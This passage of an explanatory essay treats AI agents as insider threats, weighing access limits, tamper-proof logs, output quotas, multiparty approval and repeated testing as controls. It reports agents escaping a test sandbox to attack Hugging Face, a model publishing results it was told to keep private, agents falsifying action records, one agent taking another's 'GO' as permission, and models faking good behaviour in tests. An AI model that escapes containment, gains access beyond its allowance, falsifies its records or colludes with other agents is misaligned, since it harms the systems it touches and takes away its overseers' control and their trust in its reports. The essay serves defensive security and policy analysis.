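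The incident gives Apollo's argument good evidence that agents can act far outside their instructions, but weaker evidence about the misuse of authorised access, because these agents started with very little access and broke in to get more. A case that OpenAI disclosed a day earlier resembles ordinary insider risk more closely. Transformer reports that an unreleased model told to keep its test results private hacked its way onto the internet and published them on GitHub.

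### Which defences still work

Access limits constrain an account whether a person or an AI agent uses it. Least privilege may be easier to apply to agents than to people. A company can create an account for an agent to do one task and delete it an hour later without offending anyone. It can also record every command the agent runs, which most employees would find intolerable if it were done to them.

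Records of an agent's actions have to be stored where the agent can't alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, though only on a small scale. Output limits also need to cover all agents combined. If 1,200 agents each had the 1 GB monthly quota that RAND suggested for researchers, together they could take a 250 GB copy of a model in about six days.

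Fear of punishment can't deter an agent as it can an employee, because an agent can't go to prison or lose a salary. A company can train a model to behave differently, but training can also make its behaviour worse. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

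A company can't run anything close to a background check on an agent either, because an agent has no debts or former employers to ask about. The company has to rely on testing the model before using it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no such test can detect what it calls an "agentic insider threat". But it defines this threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and goes wrong only in use, so the claim is true by definition and doesn't tell us how common such agents are.

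Testing a model also has an advantage over any check on a person, because a company can repeat the test thousands of times. Suppose a model would try to steal the weights in one of every 1,000 situations that allowed it. A company that staged 3,000 such situations would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real work, which is doubtful. Delaney and colleagues note that models sometimes fake good behaviour.

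Replacing people with agents weakens multiparty authorisation most. If two employees each have an independent 0.1% chance of being malicious, the chance that both are is one in a million. But if the approvers are two copies of a model that share every fault, and the model has a 0.1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both are misaligned is still one in 1,000, so the second approval adds no protection. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, puts the share of human employees who are insider threats below 0.1%, but warns that the share among internal agents could be close to 100%.

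Real copies don't always act alike, because they have different tasks and see different messages. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in, while a few refused. These agents could read each other's messages, so reviewers that work separately might object more often. Still, an agent's approval can mean very little. In one exchange in OpenAI's account, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another agent posted "GO", and the first treated this as permission.

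Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but perhaps not much if the same company trained both. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the July attack. Code review by another agent can catch ordinary mistakes cheaply, but it shouldn't count as the independent approval that RAND requires for changes to sensitive code.

### Staff who misuse internal models

A malicious employee can use a perfectly obedient model to do more harm, a danger that Delaney and colleagues separate from misbehaviour by the model itself. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters, so that researchers can measure what the models can do. An employee with access to one could ask for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and get an answer that the public version would refuse to give.

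Most controls that protect weights don't prevent this, since the employee doesn't need to copy the weights. An output limit of 400 KB an hour might delay a theft of the weights by decades, but it would let through more than 100 pages of instructions every hour. The company has to control who may use the unrestricted version, and for what.

An employee might also use an agent to reach things the employee isn't allowed to access. Someone without permission to read the weights could ask an agent that has permission to copy them, perhaps by disguising the request as a routine backup. The company can prevent this by never giving an agent more access than the person instructing it.

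Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report on this risk to regulators under three headings. For means, a company would test how much more harm someone could do with the internal model than with models already available to the public. For motive, it would describe how it vets staff and how often they break security rules. For opportunity, it would state how many people can query each internal model, fine-tune it, reach its weights or use a version with weaker filters. The count would include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They recommend putting all this in a confidential annex, because the details would help a thief.

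They also expect some of these arguments to last longer than others. A company that relies on its model being too weak to help a criminal will have to abandon that argument as the model improves. Access controls remain useful for longer if the company keeps testing them.

Anthropic excluded some of these insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. Delaney and colleagues quote its February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This gives some support to critics who suspected Anthropic had narrowed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one.

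Transformer points out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for how developers manage risks from internal use of AI. In California, developers can file their regular reports privately, and a single adviser is responsible for reviewing them.

### Is "insider" the right word?

The July incident showed no sign of the grudge, greed or secret loyalty that the word "insider" suggests. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, says in SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident was "less about models 'going rogue'" and more about the infrastructure and controls around them. He wants security boundaries outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't override them.

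On this view, companies need better software security rather than a new category of insider. They already know how to isolate untrusted programs, restrict permissions and block outgoing traffic. This view is largely right about weight theft, because a hardware limit on outgoing data works equally well against a spy, a careless engineer and an agent, and the company doesn't have to know anyone's motive.

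Apollo's definition answers the complaint about the word because it doesn't require malice. The claim that ordinary security is enough is harder to defend. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents still found previously unknown flaws in it. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also found that, in the same kind of test, a model could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the public ChatGPT service's instructions and surrounding software. A company that worked only on containment and ignored how its agents behave would miss that improvement.

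Brandwine's principle also gets harder to follow when agents write most of the code. If an agent can change the program that enforces an output limit, the boundary is no longer outside the agent's control. The company then has to decide, as it does with human administrators, who may change the controls and who must approve the changes.

People can't read everything AI agents write, but they may not need to. Suppose agents write 8,000 code changes a month, and one person can check ten a day. Checking them all would take 40 people working 20 days each. If only 2% of the changes affect the controls that protect the weights, one person could check those 160 changes in 16 days.
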